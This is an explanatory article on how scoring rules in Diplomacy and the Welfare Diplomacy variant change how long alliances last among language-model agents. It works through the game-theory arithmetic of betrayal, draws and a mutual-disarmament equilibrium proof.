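# How Win Conditions and Scoring Rules Change Alliance Stability Among Language-Model Agents

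## The game, the agents and what counts as a stable alliance

Diplomacy, published by Allan Calhamer in 1959, is a board game for seven players set in Europe before the First World War. Players talk in private, promise one another help and then write their moves in secret, so misplaced trust alone can lose a player territory. Researchers in artificial intelligence have used the game since the 1980s to study negotiation, and some now put language models, the programs behind chatbots, in all seven seats. In the standard game only one player can win outright. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) proposed a variant with no winner, in which each player scores for the territory it holds beyond what it uses to support its armies and fleets. The two versions share a map and most of their rules, so they are convenient for studying how win conditions affect alliances.

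### The rules of standard Diplomacy

Each player runs one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 provinces that are supply centers, and a player can keep only as many units (armies and fleets) as it holds centers. Russia starts with four centers and every other power with three, which leaves 12 unowned. The first player to hold 18 after a Fall turn wins alone, which is called a solo victory. Taking every unowned center would bring a power to only 15, or 16 for Russia, so nobody can win alone without taking centers from other players.

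A game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and the players negotiate before each one. The current official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), gives them 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 before each later one. They may bargain, threaten, spread rumors or sign documents, but "nothing said is binding," as Calhamer put it in *Introduction to Diplomacy*. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and all the players reveal their orders at once. The only element of chance is the draw that decides who plays which country.

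A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also carry an army across water. Support makes allies necessary. Every unit has a strength of one, and a tie leaves the defender in place, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. Suppose a German army is in Burgundy. A French army attacks it from Marseilles, and a second French army in Gascony supports the attack instead of moving. The attack now has a strength of two against one, and the German army must retreat or disband. An English army in Belgium could have given the same support, because a player may support any other player's unit.

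Support fails, though, if the order doesn't exactly match the supported move or if a unit from a third province attacks the supporting unit. An ally who promised support can also write a different order, which the other player discovers when the orders are revealed.

In winter, after the Fall turn, players adjust their unit counts without talking. A player controls a center if one of its units is there at the end of Fall, and keeps control after the unit leaves until another player occupies it. Players with more units than centers must remove the excess. Those with more centers than units may, but need not, build new units in vacant centers of their home country. A captured center therefore usually gives the attacker one more unit and the victim one fewer, so betrayals tend to compound.

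Most games between experienced players end before anyone has 18 centers. In Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the only alternative to a solo victory was a draw by agreement, shared equally among all survivors. The 2023 edition added the option of ending at a fixed turn or hour, with victory for whoever holds the most centers. Both editions tell beginners that a player needs help to survive but "must eventually stand alone" to win.

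### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text. In the setups described here, it has not been trained for this particular game. Software around the model, often called scaffolding or a harness, describes the position in words, sends the description to the model as a prompt and passes the model's answer to a program that enforces the rules.

The agents that Mukobi and colleagues built show the steps. The first part of the prompt names the power the model is to play, describes the scoring rule and sets the format of the answer. The second part holds the state of the game:

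- short summaries of the messages the player sent and received in earlier turns, and the full text of those in the current turn
- every player's orders from the last three turns
- who owns which center, where each unit stands and where it could go
- the kinds of order that are legal at this point.

The model's answer also follows a fixed sequence: private reasoning of up to 500 words, a list of intended orders, and messages to particular powers or to everyone. In one prompt that the researchers print, the model plays Germany in the Fall of 1903, with four supply centers, a fleet in Denmark and an army in Munich, during the second of three message rounds. The harness then delivers the messages and calls all the models again for the third round. Only the orders from the last round count.

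The model has no memory between calls beyond what the prompt contains, and older conversations survive only as summaries of under 150 words, which a language model also writes. If Germany promised in 1901 to stay out of Burgundy, the prompt in 1905 contains that promise only if a summary included it.

Other teams have built similar systems. In *AI Diplomacy*, a public series of games that the media company Every launched in June 2025 with 18 models, each power may send up to five messages per negotiation phase, each either private or broadcast. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a private diary and a list of its legal moves. After every negotiation round, the model labels each of the other powers on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. If a model takes longer than 30 seconds or writes an illegal order, the harness tries again, and if that fails,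 the unit holds.

The game engine rejected roughly 6% to 14% of the orders that Duffy and colleagues' models wrote. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the earlier version of the paper, notes in an appendix that general-purpose models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong when they did. Since support is how one player helps another, missing or incorrect support orders can break an alliance between two such agents even when both have written, in public and in private, that they will keep it.

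The model also receives the goal of the game as text. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), for example, the prompt instructs a model to negotiate so that the other player makes moves that benefit the model's own position. Changing what counts as winning means changing both the program's rules and the prompt, and the new wording may affect the model's behavior independently of the rules.

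### Zero-sum games, general-sum games and equilibrium

A game is zero-sum, or constant-sum, when the players' scores always add up to the same total. Standard Diplomacy is constant-sum if a solo winner scores 1 and the players in a draw split that 1 equally. Three survivors who agree to a draw get 1/3 each. If two of them eliminate the third before agreeing to a draw, they get 1/2 each. Each ally gains 1/6, and their combined gain equals the 1/3 that the eliminated player loses.

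Zero-sum games with more than two players leave plenty of room for cooperation, as long as another player loses by it. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Matching. Three players each pick one of two actions. If all three match, each gets 1/3. If one differs, that player gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. If the third player always picks the first action, the other two do best by both picking the second, but either one who does so alone gets nothing. The alliance benefits both of them but requires each to trust the other. Hughes and colleagues call such a situation an alliance dilemma, and they found one in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games.

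In a general-sum game the total itself can grow or shrink. Imagine two neighboring powers that have agreed not to attack each other, with these invented scores (the first power's score comes first in each cell):

| | Second power keeps the pact | Second power attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First power keeps the pact** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First power attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two powers' total score is 4 if both keep the pact, 3 if one attacks and 2 if both attack. They can therefore do well or badly as a pair, which is impossible in standard Diplomacy because the total is fixed.

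A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Let uᵢ(π) be player i's expected score when everyone follows the strategies π. The strategies π are a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(π) for every player i and every alternative strategy πᵢ′, where π₋ᵢ is the other players' unchanged strategies. In the table, mutual attack is an equilibrium because a power that alone switched to keeping the pact would fall from 1 to 0. Under mutual peace, a power would raise its score from 2 to 3 if it alone attacked, so mutual peace is not an equilibrium.

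One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Peace at 2, 2 dominates war at 1, 1, yet war is the only equilibrium in the table. If the two powers meet again turn after turn, the fear of retaliation can make peace an equilibrium too. In a constant-sum game, no outcome dominates any other, because one player can gain only if another loses. Mukobi and colleagues' main complaint about standard Diplomacy as a test of cooperation is that the seven players, taken together, have nothing to cooperate about.

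### Two meanings of a stable alliance

People who call an alliance stable may mean that it lasts, which is best judged from the record of players' orders. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 249 online games between humans. They counted two players as established friends after at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support spanning at least three seasons, and counted a betrayal when such a friendship ended in at least two hostile acts, such as an invasion. By their figures, a friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. They also observed that allies often settle for a shared win, but that these coalitions can break up when a member sees a chance of a more prestigious solo victory.

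With language models, researchers can measure more than support. Duffy and colleagues collect labels, from enemy to ally, that show how each model describes its relationships as the game goes on. They also use one language model to pick out promises in the messages and another to check them against the next set of orders. This check is useful but rough. When the researchers repeated the judging on 50 messages, the judges agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. A failure to act also counts as a broken promise, so a botched support order can look like deliberate betrayal.

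In the other sense, an alliance is stable if no member could gain by leaving it. Mukobi and colleagues use the word in roughly this way, for arrangements that give nobody a strong incentive to deviate. The usual formal version, Nash equilibrium, is fairly weak. It rules out gains from one player leaving alone but not from two leaving together, and it assumes that everyone knows everyone else's strategy, which is hardly the case in a game of secret orders.

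An alliance can be stable in the first sense and not in the second. Suppose Russia and Turkey have been allies since 1901 in a game of standard Diplomacy and have kept every promise. In Fall 1909, Russia holds 17 centers, Turkey 12 and England the remaining five. Turkey has left Bulgaria empty, Russia has an army next to it in Rumania, and no one threatens Russia's own centers. If Russia leaves Bulgaria alone and all three survivors agree to a draw, Russia scores 1/3. If the army takes Bulgaria, Russia has 18 centers and scores 1, and the game ends before Turkey can retaliate. If Russia chooses the draw, the alliance will have lasted the whole game, even though Russia could have tripled its score by breaking it.

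The order record alone does not show why Russia held back. A human might be loyal, or might want to play with the same people next week. A language model might have missed the empty center, or written an order that the engine rejected. Long alliances among agents are therefore weak evidence of good incentives, and even weaker when every agent is a copy of the same model and none ever tests the others. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) found in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* that communities of agents that negotiated agreements did better than agents that could not, but were vulnerable to a peer that broke its agreements.

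Comparing the two versions of the game has to address both meanings of stability. The first question is whether alliances last longer when only the way of winning changes and the models and map stay the same. If they do, the second question is whether that makes the agents good cooperators.

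## Choosing a win condition: what solo wins, draws and shared points reward

Diplomacy players have argued for decades about how to score a game that nobody wins outright. Full games are long, and tournaments have limited time. The choice of scoring rule also affects alliances, because it changes how much a player gains or loses by betraying an ally. Anyone who wants to test whether a rule change makes alliances last longer needs to work out those gains and losses first.

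In a hypothetical late position with four survivors, France holds 12 of the 34 supply centers, Germany 10, Turkey 7 and Italy 5. France and Germany are allies, but Germany has left Munich open. If France takes it, the counts become 13, 9, 7 and 5. The table shows the scores if the game ended just before or just after the capture.

| Scoring rule | France (attacker) | Germany (victim) | All four together |
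|---|---|---|---|
| Solo victory only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Draw-size | 1/4 → 1/4 | 1/4 → 1/4 | 1 → 1 |
| Sum-of-squares | 45.3% → 52.2% | 31.4% → 25.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Square root of centers | 3.464 → 3.606 | 3.162 → 3.000 | 11.508 → 11.487 |

### What each rule pays for a betrayal

If only a solo victory counts, capturing Munich is worth nothing in itself, because France would still be five centers short of 18. The capture has value only if it improves France's chance of winning later, and it may not, since Germany could then join Turkey and Italy against France. Calhamer's *Objectives Other Than Winning* (1974) explains why a win takes 18 centers: a power that size faces at most 16 units, and if their owners are disunited, it can generally go on to conquer the whole board.

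Under the turn limit in Renegade Game Studios' 2023 rulebook, the player with the most centers wins, and tied players share the victory. This shifts the temptation to betray to the weaker ally. France, with 12 centers to Germany's 10, is already ahead and does not need Munich. But if Germany took one center from France on the last turn, both would have 11, and Germany would share the win instead of losing.

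Draw-size scoring gives all the points to a solo winner and otherwise splits them equally among the survivors. With four survivors, France's share of a draw is 1/4 whether or not it holds Munich. Eliminating Italy would raise the shares of France, Germany and Turkey to 1/3, so all three have a motive to do it. Their shares of a draw don't depend on who takes Italy's five centers, but it still matters to all three because France would have 17 centers if it took them all, one short of a solo victory.

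Calhamer defended splitting a draw equally among the survivors. He argued that any survivor might have won if the game had continued, and that larger powers that resent sharing with a tiny one can refuse the draw for a few moves and try to eliminate it. If they fail, he thought, the tiny power has earned its share. It may have a strong position, a powerful friend, or attackers who cannot agree on who gets its territory.

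Sum-of-squares scoring also gives a solo winner all the points, but in a draw it gives larger survivors a larger share. A player with cᵢ centers receives cᵢ² / Σⱼ cⱼ², summed over all survivors. In the example, the capture raises France's share from 144/318, or 45.3%, to 169/324, or 52.2%. This gain of 6.9 percentage points is more than twice the 2.9 points France would gain if shares were proportional to centers. Germany loses 6.4 points. Turkey and Italy lose 0.3 and 0.1 points, even though their center counts don't change.

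Squaring therefore makes small thefts from an ally attractive and also changes how players treat weak powers. If Italy fell to one center and the others held 14, 11 and 8, Italy's share would be under 0.3%, compared with 25% under draw-size scoring. In the thread *Moderate scoring systems* on the forum of webDiplomacy, an online platform for the game, a player complains that those with one or two centers have almost no reason to fight for survival, while stronger players fight over centers of no strategic value. However, squaring also gives Germany a reason to protect Italy from France. If France took all five Italian centers, Germany's share would fall from 31.4% to 22.8%, even though there would be one fewer survivor.

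In an appendix, Mukobi and colleagues also discuss ending the game after a fixed number of years and scoring each player by the square root of its centers, or by another concave function, so that each additional center is worth less than the one before. If France took Munich from Germany, France would gain 0.14 and Germany would lose 0.16, so their combined score would fall slightly.

France still gains by taking Munich under the square-root rule. If it cares only about its own score, it should take the center when the game is about to end and Germany cannot retaliate. Some captures also raise the combined score. If Italy took a center from France, Italy would gain 0.21 and France would lose 0.15. The rule favors an even spread of centers, and some captures make the spread more even.

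Scoring each power by the square root of its centers discourages war mainly by making it a bad gamble. Suppose two powers hold 10 centers each and are equally likely to win five from the other. Fighting gives each an expected score of about 3.05, compared with 3.16 for staying at peace. Mukobi and colleagues expect less conflict under a sufficiently concave score because the risk of losing centers would often outweigh the prospect of taking them.

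### Why the total stays fixed, and when it does not

Draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring both divide a pot. On webDiplomacy, which used both rules in 2023, the pot consists of points that the players bet at the start. The survivors' shares always add up to the whole pot, so the game is constant-sum. A rule that counts only solo victories is also constant-sum if every game has a winner. If a game could end with no winner and no points for anyone, the total would be 0 in some games and 1 in others.

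The official rules let survivors "share equally" in a draw, but they do not mention a pot or give the draw a numerical value. In another webDiplomacy thread, *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, a player objects that the phrase encourages eliminations only if players already think in zero-sum terms, and that they have no reason to do so unless somebody ranks them across many games. The objection is fair, because whether standard Diplomacy is zero-sum depends partly on the value that organizers and researchers assign to a draw.

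Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* shows how much can turn on that number. The essay compares two ways to score a draw among K of the N players. One gives each survivor N/K points, which is draw-size scoring with a pot of N. The other gives each N − K, the number of players who did not survive. With seven players, the results are:

| Result | Each survivor under N/K | Total | Each survivor under N − K | Total |
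|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo victory | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Two-way draw | 3.5 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Three-way draw | 2.33 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Seven-way draw | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In a seven-player game (N = 7) where K players share the win, a player who turns a two-way draw into a solo victory doubles its score under N/K, from 3.5 to 7. Under N − K, the same betrayal raises its score only from 5 to 6, and the total points awarded vary with K. The essay argues for the equal split, N/K, partly because a shared result avoids the hardest stage of the game and so deserves less credit. A researcher who wanted lasting alliances might choose N − K instead.

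Calhamer thought that raising the reward for draws might lead players to aim for one from the start, while lowering it would give them less reason to unite against a leader. Games built for language models can set the reward high or low. For example, *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, awards 3 points for a win but only 1 to each side for a draw, so the total is lower when neither side wins.

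### Why alliances form anyway, and why they end

Even with a fixed total, joining an alliance can be rational, because its members can gain what outsiders lose. Calhamer describes a postal game in which the three survivors held 17, 11 and 6 centers. The second player could have secured second place by giving the leader a center, but cared only about wins and draws. The third player wanted to finish second, but attacking the second player would have let the leader win at once. So the two weaker players fought together for a three-way draw and eventually got it. Under draw-size scoring, each of them received 1/3 instead of the nothing they would have received if the leader had won.

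That alliance was easy to keep because betrayal would have been suicidal. More often, allies face an alliance dilemma. Hughes and colleagues formally define this for two potential allies, holding the other players' behavior fixed. Both must do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, and each must prefer joint cooperation to cooperating alone. There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed, if exploiting a loyal partner gains a player more than cooperating, or fear, if being exploited is worse than mutual defection.

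The Matching game described earlier illustrates fear. Hughes and colleagues illustrate greed with Odd One Out, in which three players each choose one of two actions. A player who differs from the other two gets 1 and they get nothing, while if all three match, each gets 1/3. If the third player always chooses the first action, the other two can get 1/3 each by choosing it as well. If only one of them switches to the second action, it gets 1. If both switch, the third player gets 1. In simulations, two agents that learned by trial and error drifted toward both switching and ended up with nothing. Similarly, two Diplomacy allies who both try for a solo victory can let a third player win.

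Hughes and colleagues also built a slower game, called Gifting, that resembles an exchange of support orders. Three players start with five chips each in their own color. On each turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. When nobody has chips of their own color left, the player with the most chips wins, and tied players split a payoff of 1. If everyone always discards, each player gets 1/3, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, since a gift only helps a rival. Two players who swapped chips would get 1/2 each, but each would do better by accepting a gift and giving nothing back.

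Three agents that learned independently soon stopped giving and settled on the three-way draw. When the researchers replaced one with a program that copied another agent's gifts, that agent learned to give, and the pair got their 1/2 each. The learning agents could benefit from an alliance with an already reliable partner, but they did not create one themselves. Language models might not fail in the same way because, unlike these agents, they can discuss terms and start out trained on a great deal of text about human bargaining.

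So Long Sucker, a parlor game that some of the founders of game theory invented around 1950 and that language models now play too, makes the end of an alliance part of the design. Hausner, Nash and colleagues (1964), in *So Long Sucker*, give the rules:

- Each of four players starts with seven chips of one color.
- A player moves by placing a chip on the table or on an existing pile, and then normally chooses who moves next from among the players whose color is not in that pile.
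- When someone plays two chips of the same color in a row on one pile, the player of that color captures it, removes one chip from the game and keeps the rest.
- A player who receives the move with no chips left is out, unless another player donates a captured chip.
- The last survivor wins.

Players may make any deal they like, as long as they do it at the table, and breaking a deal carries no penalty.

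Players need such deals because a capture usually requires someone else to pass the move. *So Long Sucker*, De Carufel and Jerade's (2024) analysis of the game's final stage, gives an example. Yellow is running out of chips, and Red wants to capture a pile that contains a yellow one. Yellow plays on an empty pile and passes the move to Red. Red makes the capture and gives Yellow the yellow chip as promised, though the rules would have allowed Red to keep it.

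A player therefore needs a coalition to win, but Shubik (2017) recalls in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* that a coalition is not enough, and that the player must also double-cross the partner at some point. If two allies outlast the others, only one of them can win. Each can foresee this, so each has a reason to strike slightly before the other does. The same logic applies in Diplomacy when only a solo victory counts, because an alliance may make sense for several game years, but one ally can win only if the other loses.

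A player considering a betrayal also has to consider revenge. Shubik writes that Nash once double-crossed John McCarthy, whom Shubik counts as a fifth inventor of the game. McCarthy was furious and used his few remaining moves to punish Nash. Nash objected that McCarthy could easily have calculated that the double-cross was in Nash's interest. But if Nash had expected the punishment, the double-cross might not have been in his interest. Revenge can deter a betrayal only if the victim still has moves to make, and a capture that completes a solo victory leaves none. In *Agent Island* (2026), a winner-take-all game for seven AI players, eliminated players can still retaliate because they vote on the winner.

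The reward for finishing second also changes how an alliance ends. De Carufel and Jerade describe a version of So Long Sucker in which the first player out scores 1, the next 2, then 3, and the survivor 4. The total is always 10, so the game remains constant-sum. But two allies who outlast the others are sure of at least 3 each, so the final betrayal gains only one more point, whereas in the original game it decides who gets the whole reward.

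Rewards for second place have a similar effect in Diplomacy, which is why Calhamer disliked them. A leader can offer second place to the most dangerous rival and, as Arkenstone Publishing points out, will keep the promise, since the leader loses nothing by keeping it. Such a pact may be very stable, and it leaves the other players without the one player who could have organized resistance.

Under draw-size scoring, an alliance need not end in betrayal. If a failed attempt at a solo victory means elimination, a member of a three-way alliance gains from trying only if the chance of success is above 1/3, because the draw is worth a guaranteed 1/3. In a two-way alliance, the chance must exceed 1/2. Eliminating outsiders therefore makes the survivors less willing to gamble, but it also brings them closer to the 18 centers needed to win. If two players hold 17 each, either can win by taking one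 more center.

With sum-of-squares scoring, the threshold for attempting a solo victory depends on a power's size. France, with 45.3% of the points, should be reluctant to risk them all on a solo, while Italy, with 7.9%, should take almost any chance. Small captures endanger an alliance more than solo attempts do, especially near a known end date. Arkenstone Publishing describes a "last year mad centre grab" in tournaments that stop early and count centers, and says it makes them almost a different game.

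### Three criteria for a test of cooperation

Mukobi and colleagues want more from a game than alliances that last a while. They set out three criteria for a game that is meant to measure how well AI systems cooperate:

- **Global cooperation that makes sense for each player.** All the players should be able to do better by working together. More formally, some Nash equilibria should Pareto-dominate others, and reaching a good outcome should take real cooperative skill.
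- **Skilled play that favors cooperation.** Playing well should depend more on skills that help everyone cooperate than on betrayal or on collusion against outsiders.
- **Bargaining problems.** Players should disagree about which of several good, stable outcomes they prefer, and risk ending up with something worse for everyone if they cannot settle on one.

They argue that standard Diplomacy fails all three. The case is strongest on global cooperation, since no outcome of a constant-sum game dominates another.

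Mukobi and colleagues claim that players of the standard game cannot cooperate indefinitely, except that a coalition can work together for a draw. France, Germany and Turkey, for example, could eliminate Italy, hold a position in which nobody can reach 18 supply centers, and split the points without ever betraying one another. Calhamer worried that three or four players might plan this from the start. The coalition still gains at Italy's expense, because the average score in any game is 1/7, the same as each player would get if all seven agreed to a draw in Spring 1901.

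The argument is less secure about skilled play. Mukobi and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that a good player spends much of the game deceiving and undermining others, but they do not measure this. The two weaker players in Calhamer's postal game had to find a joint plan, trust a recent enemy and expose their territory to each other. Those are cooperative skills by most definitions. They fail the criterion only because it requires cooperation among everyone, and the two players used them against another player.

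The criticism about bargaining also depends partly on definition. A bargaining problem among all seven players requires an outcome that is worse for all of them, which a constant-sum game cannot have. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that smaller groups face such problems. In the running example, France, Germany and Turkey would each gain 1/12 of the pot by eliminating Italy, but if they cannot agree on who gets the five centers, Italy may survive and none of the three will get that gain. Standard Diplomacy can therefore test bargaining within alliances, but Mukobi and colleagues say it is difficult to turn this into a simple measure of cooperation.

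Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, favor many-player zero-sum games partly because winning is a clear measure of performance. They argue that general-sum games have no standard measure, which makes agents hard to compare. They seem right that a winner's score is easy to read, but it also seems true that such a score mixes cooperation with conquest. A general-sum score can reward cooperation directly, but someone then has to decide how to add up the players' results and whom to pair them with.

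### Why a concave score might be too easy

The square-root rule would fix some of the faults that Mukobi and colleagues find in standard Diplomacy. They accept that it might produce better and worse equilibria, little betrayal and real disagreements over who gets what. But players have little room for joint gains. Once they own all 34 centers, one can hold more only if another holds less, so no final division dominates another. They can do better together only by claiming unowned centers and avoiding risky wars.

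Mukobi and colleagues mainly doubt that this would take much skill. They suspect that good players would take the unowned centers and then leave their units where they are until the end, or nearly so. In the running example, all four powers could keep their full armies and stop moving. Each could still defend itself, so none would have to trust the others much.

A welfare score, which gives players points for centers they hold beyond their number of units, makes peace harder to arrange. Players gain by disbanding units, but doing so makes their centers easier to take. They have to agree on who disarms and when, so that nobody is tempted to keep an army and attack the rest. Mukobi and colleagues regard this as a new kind of cooperative skill, which the square-root game would not require. They offer the comparison as a conjecture and report no games under the square-root rule.

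The easier rule may still suit a researcher who only wants to know whether scoring affects how long alliances last. It changes only the score and the stopping time, and leaves the players with the same armies and the same reasons to build them.

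## Writing a welfare rule: when mutual disarmament is stable

Welfare Diplomacy keeps the map, the units and the secret orders of the standard game. Mukobi and colleagues list three changes:

- After each winter, every player receives Welfare Points equal to the number of supply centers it controls minus the number of units it has on the board.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years, and reaching 18 centers has no special effect.
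- Each player's objective is to maximize its own Welfare Points. There is no winner.

A power with five centers and five units therefore earns nothing that year. If it keeps only one unit, it earns four points, and if it disbands all five, it earns five. Over ten years with the same five centers, the totals are 0, 40 and 50 points, respectively.

The variant also needs a looser winter rule. In the standard game, according to Renegade Game Studios' quick-start rules, players disband units in winter only if they have fewer centers than units. In Welfare Diplomacy, each winter a player may disband any number of units or build as many as its centers allow, but not both.

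Players never lose points they have earned. A power that loses all its centers in 1908 keeps its points from 1901 to 1907, so an attacker can take only what the victim would have earned in the remaining years. Players are also supposed to care about their own total, not their rank. The prompt for the language models states this explicitly because if players wanted to finish ahead of one another, one player's gain would again be another's loss.

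### What a unit costs and what it protects

Each year, the seven players' points add up to the number of centers they own minus the number of units they keep. The most they can earn together is 34, when every center has an owner and nobody has an army. If France takes Munich from Germany, one point a year passes from Germany to France and the total stays the same. But keeping armies lowers the total. If France and Germany each keep five units to fight over Munich, they give up ten points a year between them.

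A player who expects peace should disband early. In a ten-year game, disbanding a unit in the first winter earns ten points by the end, compared with one point for disbanding it in the last winter. Disbanding is dangerous because a lone attacker, which cannot dislodge a lone defender, can move into an empty center. A power without units also cannot build any until the next winter, and then only in vacant home centers that it still controls, so an attack that starts in Spring faces no new units for a whole year.

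Attacking also lowers the attacker's own score at first. A unit subtracts one point each winter and can capture at most one center a year, because ownership changes only after the Fall turn. Suppose a disarmed power builds one unit in the winter of 1905, which puts it one point behind. In 1906 it takes an undefended center and disbands the unit, which brings it back to even. If nobody retaliates, it gains a point every year from 1907, the second year of the raid.

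This arithmetic weakens the last-year rush for centers that is a problem in some tournaments. A unit built in the winter before the final year can at best gain back the points lost by building it. However, a power that has kept units for defense has already given up points for them and can still use them for one last capture.

The reward a rule gives players for peace also matters. Pulsipher's *Variant Design* includes Pacifist Diplomacy, an older hobby variant by Nicky Palmer. A player who neither takes a center from another player nor loses one during a year may build a bonus unit, but the winner is still whoever controls a majority of the centers. The comment printed with the rules describes the purpose as holding back and "building up forces for a big offensive later." Players cannot attack with Welfare Points, so a long peace does not leave them better armed.

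### Six players who disarm together

Mukobi and colleagues expect the full game to have equilibria in which players occupy the neutral centers (those that nobody owns at the start) and then disarm on a schedule that gives no one a reason to cheat. They prove this only for a toy version with at least six players.

Each player in the toy game starts with one home center and one unit. Each home center borders only one neutral center, and all the neutral centers border one another. A unit therefore needs three moves to get from its own home to another player's. It moves to its own neutral center, then to the other player's neutral center, then into the other home. A year has only two moves, in Spring and Fall.

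Under the plan, each player moves into the neighboring neutral center on the first turn and then stays put until the winter of year k, when all players disband their units. Nobody gives orders for the rest of the T-year game. If one player departs from the plan, the others take its centers.

From the first year, each player has two centers and one unit and so earns one point a year. It earns two points a year once it has disbanded its unit. That makes k − 1 years at one point and T − k + 1 years at two points:

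(k − 1) × 1 + (T − k + 1) × 2 = 2T − k + 1

In a ten-year game, each player gets 20 points if all of them disarm in the first winter, 16 if they disarm in the fifth and 11 if they wait for the tenth. Every year of delay costs each player one point. (The main text of the paper suggests that players who wait until the end earn points only in the last round, but the formula in its appendix, like the calculation above, also gives them one point in each earlier year.)

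By the theorem, the plan is a Nash equilibrium with six or more players for every disarmament year k from 1 to T, except k = T − 2. Disarming in a given year also Pareto-dominates disarming a year later, because every player gains a point. If all players disarm in the first winter, each earns two points every year, the most the map can yield.

Waiting until the last winter to disband is easy to sustain. Everyone stays armed, and nobody can take an occupied center without another unit's support. A player that disbanded early, say in year 6, would earn two points that year instead of one. But in year 7, two of the others could move into both of its centers. It would then earn nothing that year instead of one point, which cancels its gain, and a unit in its home center would stop it from ever rebuilding. Three players are enough to make this threat work.

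Disarming before the last winter gives everyone more points but is harder to sustain, because someone might keep an army while the rest have none. If someone does, the other players have to rebuild and fight back together. Mukobi and colleagues see this as a case where a better equilibrium requires more cooperative capability. They suggest that some version of this ranking of equilibria should also hold in the full game, where it could help compare groups of agents.

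### One deviation, year by year

Suppose six players have agreed to disarm in year 5 of a ten-year game. That winter, five disband their units, but the sixth keeps its unit and builds another. It now has two centers and two units, so it earns nothing, while the plan would have given it two points.

In year 6, the deviator's two units face no opposition. One starts from the deviator's neutral center, crosses another player's neutral center in Spring, and takes that player's home center in Fall. The other starts from home and can reach only a second player's neutral center. These two captures give the deviator four centers.

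It could disband both units at once and earn four points, matching its score under the plan. It does better for a while if it keeps one unit. The table shows its most favorable course alongside the score it would have had under the plan.

| Winter of year | Centers held | Units kept | Points earned | Points under the plan | Running difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
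| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The others begin to rebuild in the Winter of year 6. The deviator has taken only one of their home centers, so at least four of the five can build. Their new units need the Spring turn of year 7 to reach the middle of the map, which leaves only the Fall turn to retake centers. The deviator can therefore hold four centers at the end of that year, disband its last unit and move one point ahead.

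In year 8, the deviator's centers are empty, and the other players, now fully mobilized, take all four. The deviator earns nothing for the rest of the game and finishes with 11 points instead of 16, the same score it would have had if nobody had disarmed until the last winter.

Most of the proof consists of checking other ways to play the same attack. For example, the deviator might keep both units after its first conquests. In one arrangement of the pieces, it can then end year 7 with five centers, but it has lost points for keeping two units in the meantime, so it is again only one point ahead when it disbands. If it does not disband, it cannot collect many points, because every unit it keeps cancels out a center.

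The retaliation takes some tactical skill. The punishers cannot dislodge a deviator's unit from a home center, because only one province borders it and a supporting unit has nowhere to stand. They can, however, trap the unit by occupying that province, and take the center as soon as the deviator disbands the unit. A unit in the middle of the map is easier to remove. The punishers can attack it with support, and two of them can order units into the same vacant province so that they block each other and the dislodged unit cannot retreat there.

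Mukobi and colleagues note that instead of punishing a deviator forever, the other players could give it a second chance and return to the earlier peace. That would produce more points overall, but the players would have to rebuild trust, which the researchers regard as another cooperative capability.

### Why disarming two years before the end fails

The deviator in the table is ahead for exactly one year. If the game ended in that year, the attack would pay. This happens when the players disarm in year T − 2, because the game stops just before the others can take the deviator's centers. Here is the same attack in a ten-year game for several disarmament years:

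| Everyone else disarms in year | Score for keeping to the plan | Score for attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 11 |
| 7 | 14 | 13 |
| 8 | 13 | 14 |
| 9 | 12 | 12 |

If the players disarm in year 8, the attacker gains a point. If they disarm in year 9, the attacker has time to seize two centers and disband, but that only makes up for the two points it lost by building. Disarming in year 9 is therefore an equilibrium, but a weak one, because the attacker loses nothing by trying.

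A player that disarms on time and rearms later does not get the same chance. It has one home center, so it can build only one unit, and that unit cannot reach another player's home within a year. The other five players can all build the following winter. Mukobi and colleagues show that rearming late in this way never leaves a player ahead at the end of the game, even if it begins two years earlier.

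Players in the toy game could avoid the exception by disarming in the first winter, which is better for them anyway. This fails only in a three-year game, where the first year is also year T − 2. There, immediate disarmament would give each player six points, but an attacker would get seven. Someone who runs very short games to save money may therefore be testing agents in a setting where early disarmament is unsafe.

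### What the theorem leaves open

The toy map is much simpler than the real map of Europe, because every player has the same position and everyone can tell at once whether somebody has disbanded. On the real map, powers have three or four home centers, so a disarmed power could rebuild several units in one winter and attack with all of them. Its victims could also rebuild faster, and the proof does not show which effect would be greater. The real map also has borders where a defensive move can look much like the start of an attack.

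Mukobi and colleagues wrote a program that disarms on the real map. Its seven players divide up the neutral centers in the first year and disband all their units that winter, which leaves six powers with five centers each and Italy with four. The program provides an upper limit for comparison with the language models' scores. It has no plan for punishing a player who deviates, so it does not show that immediate disarmament would be stable on that map.

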